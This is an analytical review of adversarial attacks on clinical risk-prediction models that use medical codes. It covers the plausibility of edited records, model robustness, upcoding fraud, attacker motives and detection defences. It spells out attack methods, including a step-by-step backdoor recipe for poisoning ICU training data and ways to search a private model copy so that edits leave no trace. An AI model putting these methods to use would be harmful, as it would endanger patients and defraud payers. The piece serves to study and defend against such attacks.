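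Even if every edit followed the rules, the edits could still change the patient's risk. Liu counts a change in age from 45 to 55 as plausible, and also an increase in BMI from 26 to 33.5. An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so a model should predict a higher risk at 55 than at 45. In another example, an attack lowers a 25-year-old's BMI from 35 to 18, and the program corrects it to 22.5. The corrected record is valid, but it describes someone who is no longer obese.

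Rules can also be too strict. One of Liu's rules requires anyone with COPD to have smoked or had harmful exposure at work, but some people develop the disease because of an inherited condition.

ICD-9 has some validity rules, such as the one about 496, but MedAttacker's category restriction does not enforce them. If a visit contains 490 (unspecified bronchitis) and 496, the attack can replace 490 with 491.8, which is in the same category but which the coding note forbids alongside 496. An attack that followed the official notes would produce fewer impossible records, though it would still need a separate test of whether the risk had changed.

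### Whether clinicians have judged the records

Ye and colleagues, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, and Liu all describe their edited records as reasonable or clinically plausible, but none reports asking a clinician whether they are.

In *When Background Matters* (2026), a study of attacks on medical images, three medical interns supervised by a senior expert reviewed 30 cases for each type of scan. They compared a model's answers before and after an attack and judged how faithful the altered image was to the original.

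A panel of similar size could review coded records. To test whether the edits preserve risk, each clinician would have to estimate the patient's risk from either the original or the edited record, without knowing which it was. Asking only whether a record looks genuine would test whether clinicians notice the edits. Researchers with large datasets could also compare real outcomes, for instance by checking whether patients with code 496 develop heart failure more often than otherwise similar patients with code 491.8.

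### Edits as explanations

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues give a second reason to study the edits: they show which codes a model relies on. On this view, even an edit that changes the patient's risk is useful. If adding a heart attack code greatly changes the predicted time to kidney injury, the model clearly relies on that code.

This is true of the model's response to a particular edit, but the researchers also use the 2.6-fold increase in risk to argue that the response makes medical sense. If it does, the edit is poor evidence that the model is easy to fool. Each edit needs to be judged separately, based on the direction and size of the model's response and how often the attack used the edit.

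How often an attack adds a code is a weak measure of that code's importance to the model. SurvAttack can add a code only to patients who already have a suitable related code, so a common diagnosis with many permitted related codes gives it more opportunities for additions than a rare one. It never adds a code that always fails the co-occurrence rule, however much the model depends on that code. Later edits also depend on earlier ones and might have little effect alone.

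If an edit creates a combination of codes that was absent from the training data, the model's output may be weak evidence of how it handles real patients. Validity rules would therefore make the explanations more reliable, even where they can't ensure that the edits preserve the patient's risk.

The argument works best for Sun and colleagues' purpose, which was to find measurements that staff should double-check. There, the patient stays the same and only the recorded value is wrong, so the edit doesn't have to preserve the risk that the record describes, but it does have to resemble a mistake that people or machines make. In *Susceptible temporal patterns discovery*, Zhang and colleagues propose using patterns over time to monitor patients. This use needs a further step, because a pattern that changes a prediction may have no effect on the patient's health.

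Testing the heart attack code (410) directly would be more informative than looking at its place in a ranking. Researchers could add 410 alone to the records of patients who don't have it, then compare the change in predicted risk with the change seen in real patients. A rise of roughly 2.6-fold would suggest that the model had learned the real relationship, while a fall would expose an error.

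## Which models resist better, and does this apply to the models in use now?

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the choice of target model mattered far more than the choice of attack. MedAttacker beat PWWS by at most 1.3 percentage points on average, but on the heart failure data it succeeded almost 20 points more often against HiTANet than against SAnD. These are its success rates with five edits:

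| Target model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 23.05% | 21.89% | 26.83% |
| RETAIN | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| SAnD | 3.46% | 12.93% | 4.40% |

HiTANet resisted the attacks worst on all three datasets. SAnD resisted them best on two, but on the kidney data it did worse than RETAIN.

### The advice to use Transformers

Ye and colleagues recommend building risk models from Transformers. They point out that MedAttacker succeeded for less than 5% of heart failure and dementia patients against SAnD, a Transformer, and for 8.98% and 14.68% respectively against RETAIN, a recurrent network. They leave the kidney data out of this argument. On those data, MedAttacker overturned 218 of SAnD's predictions and only 149 of RETAIN's. PWWS, the saliency ranking and RL-Attack also succeeded more often against SAnD there, so the result isn't specific to MedAttacker.

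HiTANet is a bigger problem for the advice because it also contains a Transformer, yet all six guided attacks succeeded more often against it than against either of the other models, on every dataset. Ye and colleagues suggest that MedAttacker does well against HiTANet because it chooses visits in a separate step, which suits a model that uses dates. But PWWS has no such step and still succeeded for 20% to 25% of patients.

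They prefer Transformers because, they argue, recurrent networks accumulate errors from step to step, while a Transformer processes all the steps in parallel. They cite a paper on controlling animated characters. In animation, a network often takes its own last output as its next input, so small mistakes can grow. RETAIN has no such loop because it takes a finished record and returns one score. An edit to one visit can affect how RETAIN treats the others, but that is also true of a Transformer.

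The three models differ in many ways, and each has only one set of results, so nobody can tell which part of the design made some more resistant than others. A fair test would replace the recurrent part of one model with a Transformer, keep everything else the same, and train several copies of both versions. Until someone does this, resistance to attack is not a good reason to choose a Transformer.

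### How a poor model can look robust

SAnD's low rates may have a duller explanation: a model that flags very few patients has few correct warnings for an attack to overturn.

Suppose an attack can overturn 80% of a model's correct "high risk" predictions but only 2% of its correct "low risk" ones. Here are two invented models that both have these rates. The test set has 1,848 patients, as in the heart failure data, and a quarter of them are sick.

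| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients correctly flagged (of 462) | 350 | 50 |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared (of 1,386) | 1,250 | 1,370 |
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 76.8% |
| Successful attacks | 305 | 67 |
| Attack success rate | 16.5% | 3.6% |

Model B looks more than four times as robust as model A, but it misses almost nine in ten sick patients. Its 67 losses are close to SAnD's 64 on the heart failure data.

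That doesn't prove SAnD was a model of this kind, but two facts suggest it may have been. Its designers built it for intensive-care measurements, and MedAttacker's success rate against it was nearly four times as high for kidney disease as for heart failure, although the two datasets are similar in size and record length. The Transformer design would explain that gap less easily than differences in how well the copy of SAnD trained for each disease had learned its task. HiTANet may have had the opposite problem. Luo and colleagues reported that its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was over 7% better than that of the best of twelve competing models. If HiTANet also flagged more of the sick patients here, the attack had more correct predictions to overturn.

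Overall accuracy can't by itself explain the gap between HiTANet and SAnD. If HiTANet was correct for 90% of the heart failure patients, MedAttacker overturned about 26% of its correct predictions. For SAnD's 3.46% to be the same share, SAnD would need to have been correct for only 14% of patients. The gap depends on which patients each model got right.

The distance between a score and the threshold can also be misleading when comparing models. Within one model, a record with a score of 0.95 will usually take more edits to flip than one with 0.60, but the comparison may mean nothing between models. For example, doubling all of a neural network's raw outputs before it converts them into scores raises a score of 0.60 to 0.69 and a score of 0.95 to 0.997, but leaves 0.50 unchanged. With a threshold of 0.50, every record keeps its label, edited or not, so exactly the same edits succeed even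 though the scores are further from the threshold.

Extreme scores can also hide weak points from a search. If the software rounds 0.99999 to 1, removing a code may seem to have no effect. There is a faint hint of poor guidance in SAnD's results: TextBugger succeeded for four heart failure patients and six dementia patients, while random edits succeeded for seven and ten. (These counts are too small to prove anything.)

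To test these explanations, readers would need each model's threshold, the spread of its scores, and its accuracy for sick and healthy patients separately. Ye and colleagues report none of these. In their example, a fall from 0.70 to 0.33 flips HiTANet's prediction, which shows only that its threshold was between those two scores. The most useful addition would be the number of successful attacks that were on sick patients.

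### Simple scores and boosted trees

RETAIN, SAnD and HiTANet are neural networks from 2016 to 2020, and the survival models that SurvAttack targeted are also neural networks. No published study appears to have repeated these attacks on boosted trees, foundation models pretrained on medical codes, or language models that read records. The evidence for these other models comes from tests that made random or wholesale changes to records. Other conclusions about their resistance are inferred from how each model processes a record.

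Many risk tools in clinical use are far simpler than a neural network. British family doctors estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke with QRISK, a regression formula. Simple models can also be more accurate. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (Aslam, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that predict emergency hospital admissions among British patients aged 65 and over, trained on 570,125 patients and tested on 63,347 others. A LASSO regression, which adds up weighted factors and drops the weak ones, had an AUC of 0.733. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had 0.710, and a neural network that uses the order and timing of events had 0.702.

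The two simpler models received only a yes or no for each of 190 conditions and 802 types of prescription, along with details such as age. Replacing one entry for a chronic disease therefore has no effect if another entry remains, and nor does replacing a code with another for the same condition. But a single false entry counts in full, wherever it appears in the history. MedAttacker's swaps between diagnosis codes might have little effect here, because no diagnosis was among the regression's ten most important predictors. Those ten included several drugs, such as anticoagulants, and being housebound.

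A regression is still vulnerable. Each newly added condition shifts a plain weighted sum by a fixed amount, so the best five additions for an attacker are the five with the largest weights. Greedy search always finds them, though it can miss good combinations in a neural network. If the developers publish the weights so that doctors can understand the model, an attacker can work out the edits without querying it.

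Boosted trees are harder to reason about. They consist of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026) used a popular version, XGBoost, as a comparison model and gave it the number of times each code occurred. Reducing a count from three to two affects such a model only if some tree has a threshold between those numbers. Trees have no useful gradients, so LAVA and matching pursuit would not work on them directly, but a saliency ranking or PWWS would need no changes.

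### Foundation models trained on codes

A foundation model for health records first learns general patterns from a very large number of patients, typically by predicting hidden or future codes. Developers then adapt it to a particular task. According to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), BEHRT learned from 1.6 million patients, Med-BERT from 28 million and MOTOR from 55 million. *FoMoH* (2025) lists what the developers of such models evaluated. Its three headings cover how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't, whether its probabilities are accurate, and whether it is fair to different groups, but none covers resistance to edited records.

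Some developers report robustness to changes that were not designed to fool the model. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a model that held up across health systems, where patients and coding habits differ. *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025) tested a predictor built on a language model by randomly corrupting 5% to 20% of the structured data, and the predictor outperformed the comparison models at every level of corruption. But random corruption is a weak test of resistance to attack. Random edits overturned only 30 of HiTANet's heart failure predictions, while MedAttacker overturned 426.

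Foundation models may also have a weakness that the older targets did not, because each has a fixed vocabulary that may not include all of a hospital's codes. When Gupta and colleagues applied a model called CLMBR-T to hospital records from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, they could translate only 79.4% of the recorded events and had to leave out the rest. For UK Biobank, a large British research database, *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) found matches for only 7,969 of 50,702 codes, or 16%. An attacker could exploit this by replacing a code in the model's vocabulary with a closely related one outside it, which would remove the diagnosis from the model's input while leaving it almost unchanged to a doctor reading the record.

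### Changing the order of the codes

A model that processes codes one at a time must put codes from the same visit in some order. *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) acknowledges that this artificial order limits what such a model can learn about those codes. Reordering the codes within a visit can also test the model. The patient's history does not change, so any change in the score is an error, whereas a change after any of the published swaps might not be.

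*Memorize and Rank* (2025) used one existing remedy, which is to train a language model on several copies of each history, with the codes shuffled within visits, so that it learns to ignore their order.

Other researchers have shuffled records in ways that are harder to interpret. Aslam and colleagues randomly reordered each patient's whole history 50 times. Their neural network then ranked patients less well and gave less accurate probabilities, although it caught more of the patients who were later admitted. The shuffling could not affect the simpler models, which ignore order. Reordering events across the years creates a different medical history, so a good model might be right to respond to it.

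Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, shuffled the features of MIMIC-IV patients when testing predictions of death. Performance fell sharply for Concare, a small Transformer designed for health records, but held steady for a language model they had trained. They conclude that their model reasons about what the features mean. However, the comparison favored the language model, because it can read the name next to each value. Concare relies on a fixed input order, so shuffling can put a sodium reading in the position meant for creatinine. The features were also laboratory results, so the test provides little evidence about edited codes.

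### Language models that read the record

Until recently, language models were not competitive at predicting clinical risk. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compared 15 of them with six traditional models on seven clinical outcomes, and the traditional models performed better. The language models' results also varied with the format of the record, even though the format contains no information about the patient.

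A year later, Gupta and colleagues replaced the codes in MIMIC-IV with their written descriptions and trained Mistral-7B, a fairly small language model, on the resulting text. Mistral-7B beat the other models on all four tasks. In predicting deaths in intensive care, its AUC was 0.887, compared with 0.861 for CLMBR-T and 0.817 for XGBoost.

They also tested how much the wording mattered. The AUC for intensive-care deaths fell to 0.766 when they replaced every description with a meaningless identifier, and to 0.791 when they exchanged descriptions among a patient's events of the same type. The model evidently uses the meaning of the words, which could make an attack harder or easier. Related codes often have similar descriptions, so swapping one for another might change the score less than in a model that treats codes as unrelated symbols. But MedAttacker's swap of alcohol abuse for alcohol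 dependence in remission would add the words "in remission", and a language model might give them a lot of weight. Neither result shows how the model would respond to five edits, because both changes affected the whole record.

The closest thing to a test of edits that leave a patient's risk unchanged comes from psychiatry. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) added clinically insignificant details to patient information and asked language models for the risk of hospitalization. Across 44,000 simulations, the scores shifted in nearly all settings, and a few details were enough to produce most of the effect. Prompts written in a clinical style reduced the effect somewhat, while prompts that asked for logical reasoning made it worse. The shifts were statistically significant, but with that many simulations even a small shift can be significant. However, an attacker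 could cause larger shifts by searching for the most damaging details, which the study did not do.

Language models can also act as agents that look up facts in a hospital database. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), their average success rate fell from 62.2% on clean questions to 37.9% on matched questions with noise in the records, the values or the wording. The agents were answering queries, not estimating risk, so this drop can't be converted into an attack success rate.

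The missing experiment would take a manageable amount of computing time. Gupta and colleagues' language model takes about 0.3 seconds to score a patient on one high-end graphics processor. An attack on 500 patients would take about 40 hours at the 940 queries per patient estimated earlier for PWWS. XGBoost needs only 0.0002 seconds per patient, so the same test would take less than two minutes.

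## Who could change a patient's codes, and has anyone done it?

Anyone using one of the published black-box attacks must be able to change the codes in a record and see how the score changes. Doctors and insurers change codes as part of their ordinary work, and US authorities have accused some of them of adding false ones to collect higher payments. Ye and colleagues did something different in their experiments, testing edits on a model until its prediction flipped.

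### The financial motive

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that American healthcare gives people strong reasons to fool models. A doctor's office writes the codes on an insurance claim, and the insurer's software reads them and helps decide whether to pay. Because the office wants a larger payment than the insurer wants to make, it can profit from codes that lead the software to a wrong output. The group's earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), made the same case about incentives and reported fooling three medical image classifiers.

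The best example from Finlayson and colleagues involves only true codes. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome (277.7) when a patient has obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing for the diseases that make up the syndrome instead. In their illustration, an insurer refuses a claim for metabolic syndrome, obesity and heart disease, but pays when codes for high blood pressure (401.0), high cholesterol (272.0) and raised blood fats (272.2) replace 277.7. The patient is the same, so this comes close to a risk-preserving edit, although it was found without an algorithm.

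In another example, which is imaginary, an insurer's model blocks opioid prescriptions for patients with high risk scores. To get approval, a doctor who is sure that a patient needs the drug adds codes or phrases that an algorithm has picked. In the illustration, "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse" becomes "lumbago and chronic alcohol dependence", and the patient's predicted risk of opioid abuse falls from high to low. Lumbago means back pain, and dependence is more serious than abuse, so a good model should hardly lower the risk.

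The argument is strongest for models that control payments or approvals. It is weaker for a score that only helps a hospital decide which patients to call in for a check-up, since few people would make money from a wrong score.

### Upcoding in Medicare Advantage

Payment does depend on a risk score in Medicare Advantage, an American programme in which private insurers cover about 35 million people, most of them over 65. The government pays the insurers a yearly amount for each member. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, adjusts this amount with a score that predicts the member's medical costs from diagnosis codes and details such as age.

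*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, shows how much one diagnosis can add to what Medicare pays an insurer. In 2022, Medicare would have paid $8,010 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630, or 45% more, if he also had a code for vascular disease.

Upcoding originally meant billing for a more expensive service than the one a doctor performed. In Medicare Advantage, it usually means reporting diagnoses that make members look sicker than they are. MedPAC projects that members' 2026 risk scores will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare because insurers report more diagnoses. CMS cuts all the scores by 5.9% to compensate, but they remain about 4% too high, which costs the government $22 billion.

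Fraud explains only part of this difference. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for each procedure, so they have little reason to list every diagnosis. Some of the extra codes in Medicare Advantage therefore come from more complete records. MedPAC doesn't estimate how much of the difference comes from false codes.

The size of the difference is also disputed. *MedPAC*, a memo by Buck (2026) for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites a CMS analysis that estimated it at only 1.5% to 2%. The commission MedPAC compares people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and treats any remaining difference in their scores as a difference in coding. Its estimate would be too high if members of private plans were sicker than this comparison assumes. However, several recent studies using other methods and data produced slightly larger estimates than MedPAC's.

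Audits provide better evidence that particular codes are false. *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), sampled 97 people for whom a doctor's office had reported an acute stroke but no hospital had reported one that year. The medical records didn't support the stroke code for any of them. The auditors deliberately chose cases that looked wrong, so this result doesn't apply to stroke codes in general. In some cases, someone may also have recorded an old stroke as a new one by mistake.

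In September 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported on audits of two more plans. The auditors found that the plans had often exaggerated their members' health needs, and put the overpayments at almost $180 million over two years.

Two large settlements the same year involved changes to the medical records themselves. The Villages Health, a group of clinics in Florida, reported itself to the authorities and agreed to pay $541.5 million. According to Central Florida Public Media's *The Villages Health’s $541 million settlement highlights the cost of ‘upcoding’* (2026), the group went back into patients' files months later and added diagnoses, sometimes along with monitoring, evaluations or treatments. WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers*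 (2026) adds that some of the codes allegedly came from amendments that the treating doctors had not started or approved.

The other settlement, for $556 million, was with affiliates of the health system Kaiser Permanente. Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Affiliates Agree to $556 Million False Claims Settlement* (2026) describes allegations that Kaiser pressed doctors to alter records after visits between 2009 and 2018. Kaiser did not admit liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026).

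If such allegations are true, people with a financial motive can change codes in many real records for years. Any clinical risk model that later uses those records will have false diagnoses in its input, even if nobody meant to affect the model.

### How upcoding differs from an attack found by queries

The payment formula is public and assigns a value to each group of diagnoses, so upcoders can look up which ones pay best instead of searching for weak points. They also have no reason to stop at five edits, as long as the extra diagnoses look believable.

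The formula usually responds correctly to the record it receives, and the fault is in the record. People with vascular disease cost more to treat on average, so a higher score for a record with that diagnosis is reasonable. An attack such as MedAttacker, by contrast, tends to find codes that the model overreacts to.

Insurers can exploit one fault in the formula without lying. CMS fits the formula to data from traditional Medicare, where doctors leave out many diagnoses. The cost of treating the missing conditions inflates the weights of the recorded ones. An insurer that truthfully reports every diagnosis therefore receives more than its members' care would have cost in traditional Medicare.

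CMS has responded by changing the formula. Private plans reported diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes without complications less often. CMS now gives all three of its diabetes categories the same weight, so swapping one for another doesn't change the payment. It also removed angina, a type of chest pain, which the plans with the most intensive coding had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. MedPAC estimates that the gap in 2024 scores would have been about 9% with the new formula fully in use, compared with 18% under the old one. This is good evidence that a model's owner can make some edits unprofitable, though a formula that doesn't account for the severity of diabetes presumably also predicts some patients' costs less well.

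Upcoding could become more like the published attacks if insurers got better at detecting fraud. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that billing teams might then use algorithms to find combinations of codes that pay well without being flagged. But a billing team usually learns only whether the insurer paid, not how the fraud detector scored the claim. The team would also have to submit an actual claim to test each combination, and a false claim could be used as evidence in court.

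### What each attacker could do

Of the attackers in this table, only providers and insurers have a documented history of alleged false coding. The other rows are inferences from how record systems generally work.

| Attacker | Codes they could change | Access to the model | Possible gain | What could expose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider paid by diagnosis | Most codes for their own patients | Good if the record system displays scores, poor if an insurer runs the model | Higher payments, or approval and priority for a patient | Audits, other providers' records, colleagues |
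| Insurer or vendor | Codes from home assessments and reviews of old records | Full access to its own models | Higher payments from the government | Audits, employees |
| Patient | None directly, but they can mislead a doctor | Usually none | Earlier treatment, a drug, cheaper cover | Examinations, tests, older records |
| Insider, such as a coder or IT worker | Depends on their permissions | Sometimes full access | A bribe, a favour, revenge | Access logs, colleagues |
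| Intruder | Whatever the stolen account can edit | Whatever the stolen account can see | Extortion, or harm to a particular person | Security alerts, access logs |

The published attacks best fit a provider, such as a doctor or hospital. If the software recalculates a score whenever the record changes, a doctor can test an edit by making it and checking the new score. Doing this hundreds of times would leave an obvious trail in the patient's file. But a hospital that built its own model could use a copy to search for edits that work, then enter only the final ones in the real record. The search would leave no trace in the patient's file, and a limit on queries to the live system would not stop it.

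An insurer has more reason to raise the scores that set its government payments than to fool its own model, which it could simply change. It can also add diagnoses without the patient's usual doctor. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage*, a report on health risk assessments, found that insurers received an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in these assessments or in linked reviews of records. The 1.7 million patients involved had no other record of care for those conditions. Either the diagnoses were wrong or the patients had gone without treatment they needed. Almost two thirds of the money came from assessments in patients' homes and linked reviews, which insurers or their vendors often carry out.

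Vendors have also faced legal action. The Department of Justice's *Matrix, HealthFair, and HealthFair Founder Agree to Pay $56.5M* announced settlements with two related companies and a founder over allegations that they caused insurers to submit false or invalid diagnosis codes.

A patient who wants priority can exaggerate symptoms or hide a history of smoking, but a clinician still decides which codes to enter. A model that takes patients' answers directly is easier to manipulate. For example, a patient might be able to compare the predictions from several attempts at an online version of the questionnaire that Liu attacked.

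Insiders differ in what they can access. A coder may be able to edit thousands of records without seeing any risk scores, while an engineer who maintains the model may see every score but have no permission to edit records. Two such people could work together, but that would increase the chance that one of them would reveal the scheme. Employees also expose fraud, and two former Kaiser workers will receive $95 million from that settlement as whistleblowers.

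An intruder would face the most obstacles. Reproducing SurvAttack's effect on a whole group of patients would require editing thousands of records and submitting hundreds of thousands of queries without being detected. Editing one patient's record is more realistic, but an intruder with that access may have simpler ways to cause harm.

Comparing records from different sources can expose any of these attackers. In the stroke audit, the inspector general could identify suspicious codes from the missing hospital record alone, without knowing how anyone had chosen them. A similar check might catch many of the heart attacks that SurvAttack added, because a real heart attack normally leads to hospital treatment. It would be much less useful against a swap of back pain for neck pain, where no hospital record would be expected.

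### The record of real attacks

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in healthcare. The later settlements with The Villages Health, Kaiser and Matrix involve allegations of false or invalid diagnoses, which people can add without testing a model, so they are not counterexamples.

The lack of known cases in 2019 is only weak evidence that there were none. Someone who finds a false diagnosis will probably treat it as a mistake or ordinary fraud. To recognize an attack on a model, investigators would also need to find signs that the attacker had searched for codes to change, such as a long series of nearly identical queries. A search on a private copy of the model would leave no such signs on the hospital's system. But a motive and a successful experiment don't show that anyone has carried out an attack, and they are a poor basis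 for estimating how often attacks happen.

### Corrupting the training data

An attacker might instead change a model's training records. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a hidden pattern, called a trigger, to some of these records and gives them a false outcome. The trained model works normally for most patients but predicts the false outcome when someone adds the trigger to a new record. The attacker doesn't need to query the model at that point, and one trigger can work for many patients.

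Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, tested this on predictions of death in MIMIC-III. They used 21,139 patients with 17 measurements for each of 48 hours. For the version that causes false alarms, the attack works as follows:

1. Create a random pattern of small changes for each measurement. The changes follow the way the measurement normally varies over time, so a patient's height stays nearly constant while blood pressure can move more.
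2. Add the pattern to the records of some patients who survived, leaving missing values blank, and relabel these patients as having died.
3. Wait for the victim to train a model on the data.
4. Add the same pattern to a new patient's measurements to make the model predict death.

The attack poisoned less than 5% of the data and succeeded 97% of the time on average against a logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. The models' performance on clean records hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. The attacker didn't need to know which type of model the victim would train.

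Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used gaps in the record as the trigger. Intensive-care staff don't take every measurement every hour, so about 57% of the values are missing. Software fills the gaps with earlier or standard values. It often also gives the model a second table, called a mask, that marks each real measurement with a one and each filled gap with a zero. The researchers trained a neural network on normal masks to generate a new one that looked similar. They then made the poisoned records match this mask by deleting some measurements and filling some gaps.

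This attack succeeded 98% of the time against a linear regression with 0.4% of the training data poisoned, compared with 3% for the earlier method. In a training set of 20,000 patients, 0.4% is 80 patients. With 2% poisoned, the attack lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 0.45, while performance on clean records fell by about 0.01 on average. The 0.45 drop is a worst case, because the test put the trigger on every patient with a given outcome.

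These success rates look much higher than MedAttacker's, but the attackers need far more power. They must falsify outcomes in the training data and later edit the target patient's record. The falsified outcome is death in hospital, which a hospital can check against its own files. The missing-value trigger may also require a large edit. The mask has 816 cells, and two unrelated masks with 57% of their cells empty would differ in about 400 cells. Real masks resemble each other, so the true number is probably lower, but it could still be far more than five.

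The most plausible victim is a developer who trains a model on someone else's data. Joe and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset to the public, or who controls the cloud service where a developer trains a model. An outsider would find it harder to poison a model that a hospital trains on its own records, although an insider might manage it.

Both studies altered intensive-care measurements, not medical codes. An attacker who could change codes might use a rare pair of diagnoses as the trigger, which would take only one or two edits to a patient's record. A separate experiment would have to test whether a model learns such a trigger as easily as one based on measurements, and whether a clinician would notice it.

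### Whether there are easier ways to do harm

The main objection to taking these attacks seriously is that someone who can edit a medical record doesn't need to fool a model to harm a patient. They could delete a drug allergy or change a dose, and the patient might die. Finlayson concedes in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," but replies that the likely attacker wants money. A billing department doesn't want to hurt patients, is already allowed to edit their codes, and wants the records to look normal.

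This reply works well for providers and insurers but does little to answer the objection for an intruder with a grudge. Another objection is that fraudsters, too, have an easier way to make money. Adding a diagnosis that pays well requires no machine learning, and the Medicare Advantage cases suggest that this can go on for years. Searching for a model's weak points is worth the effort only when simple upcoding stops working, or when the decision depends on a model whose rules the attacker can't look up.

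Finlayson and colleagues expect fraud to escalate. They imagine an insurer that requires a photograph of a mole before paying to remove it. Fraudsters first send pictures of other patients' moles. When the insurer starts checking whose mole it is, they switch to making invisible changes to the photograph that fool the insurer's image classifier. This sequence is plausible, but it is a prediction, and auditors could still catch some of the fraud by comparing records.

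The researchers are undecided about how soon to act. Early defences could prevent attacks before they become common, but could also commit hospitals to guarding against the wrong threat. The researchers oppose withholding vulnerable models until they are secure, because patients would lose the benefits in the meantime. They favour modest precautions that hospitals could add to their existing procedures.

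## Can edited records be detected, or models made harder to fool?

Researchers have tested most defences on intensive-care measurements, text or network traffic, and hardly any on edited medical codes. The main exception is a detector by Watson and Al Moubayed, which distinguished edited records from genuine ones with 77% accuracy. But if someone had edited one record in 1,000, a detector with that error rate would raise about 300 false alarms for each edited record it caught. Simpler measures, such as merging related codes or checking codes against doctors' notes, may protect a hospital better, although nobody appears to have tested them against these attacks.

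### Rebuilding the record

*RADAR* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector based on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a short summary and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on unedited records, so it becomes good at rebuilding the patterns found in real patients. If an edit breaks those patterns, the rebuilt record should differ noticeably from the edited one.

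RADAR runs three tests on each record and flags it if any result is above a threshold:

1. **Reconstruction error:** how far the rebuilt record is from the original.
2. **Prediction divergence:** how far the target model's output for the rebuilt record is from its output for the original.
3. **Prediction uncertainty:** how undecided the target model is about the rebuilt record. The measure is entropy, which is 0.13 when the model puts the chance of death at 97% and 0.69 when it puts it at 55%.

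The third test assumes that rebuilding undoes part of the edit and leaves the model between its two answers.

Wang and colleagues tested RADAR on intensive-care measurements from MIMIC-III that Sun and colleagues had prepared. The attacks targeted an LSTM that predicted death with 89.4% accuracy. RADAR caught more than 90% of the attacked records, and its uncertainty test contributed most to detection. Larger changes were easier to catch. Attacks designed to evade the detector escaped it more often than ordinary attacks.

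The researchers chose thresholds that let 95% of clean records pass, but it is not entirely clear from the paper whether this applies to each test or to all three together. If each test wrongly flags 5% of clean records, the three together could flag between 5% and 15%, depending on how often they flag the same ones.

When RADAR flags a record, it reverses the model's prediction. In the experiment, this made predictions more accurate on attacked records than on clean ones. Reversing predictions would be a bad idea in a hospital, because any edit that triggered the detector would change the prediction, even if the edit had not fooled the model. A person should review flagged records instead.

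Reversing the flagged predictions didn't reduce accuracy on clean records either, and sometimes improved it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the clean records RADAR flags are often ones the model had misclassified. If so, RADAR partly detects doubtful predictions rather than edits, though that is still useful.

Codes would probably be harder to check this way. Suppose an autoencoder correctly rebuilds 90% of the codes in a clean record. An average heart failure record in the MedAttacker experiments has about 164 codes, so it would come back with about 16 errors. Five swapped codes, all rebuilt wrongly, would raise the average to about 21, but clean records would often have that many by chance. A threshold that let 95% of clean records pass would catch little more than a quarter of the edited ones. (This assumes that the errors are independent, which is a simplification.)

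### Looking for edits in the model's explanation

Watson and Al Moubayed's detector examines SHAP values, which measure how much each feature of the input contributes to a prediction. Suppose a patient has two codes, A and B. The model's expected score is 0.10 when neither code is known, 0.30 when only A is known, 0.20 when only B is known, and 0.60 when both are known. Code A raises the score by 0.20 if it is revealed first and by 0.40 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.30. Code B raises the score by 0.10 or 0.30, so its SHAP value is 0.20. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

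An edit that flips a prediction usually changes something the model relies on, so it may leave an unusual pattern of SHAP values. Watson and Al Moubayed tested this idea on the two datasets where they had rerun LAVA against RETAIN. These are the accuracies of the detectors:

| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on SHAP values of clean and edited records | 77% | 81% |
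| Autoencoder trained on SHAP values of clean records | 65% | 53% |
| Variational autoencoder trained on SHAP values of clean records | 66% | 53% |
| Kernel density, an older method | 67% | 67% |

The MIMIC-III column is the closest to a test of code edits. The paper doesn't list the model's inputs, but they were most likely codes, because Wang and colleagues note that LAVA works only on features recorded as present or absent. The Henan-Renmin data consist of examination and test results.

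The best detector was trained on examples of LAVA's edits, but a hospital may not have examples of the attack it will face. On chest X-rays, the same type of detector scored 99% to 100% against the attack it was trained on, but only 46% to 58% against a different one. Watson and Al Moubayed didn't run this test on health records, so the detector's accuracy against MedAttacker is unknown.

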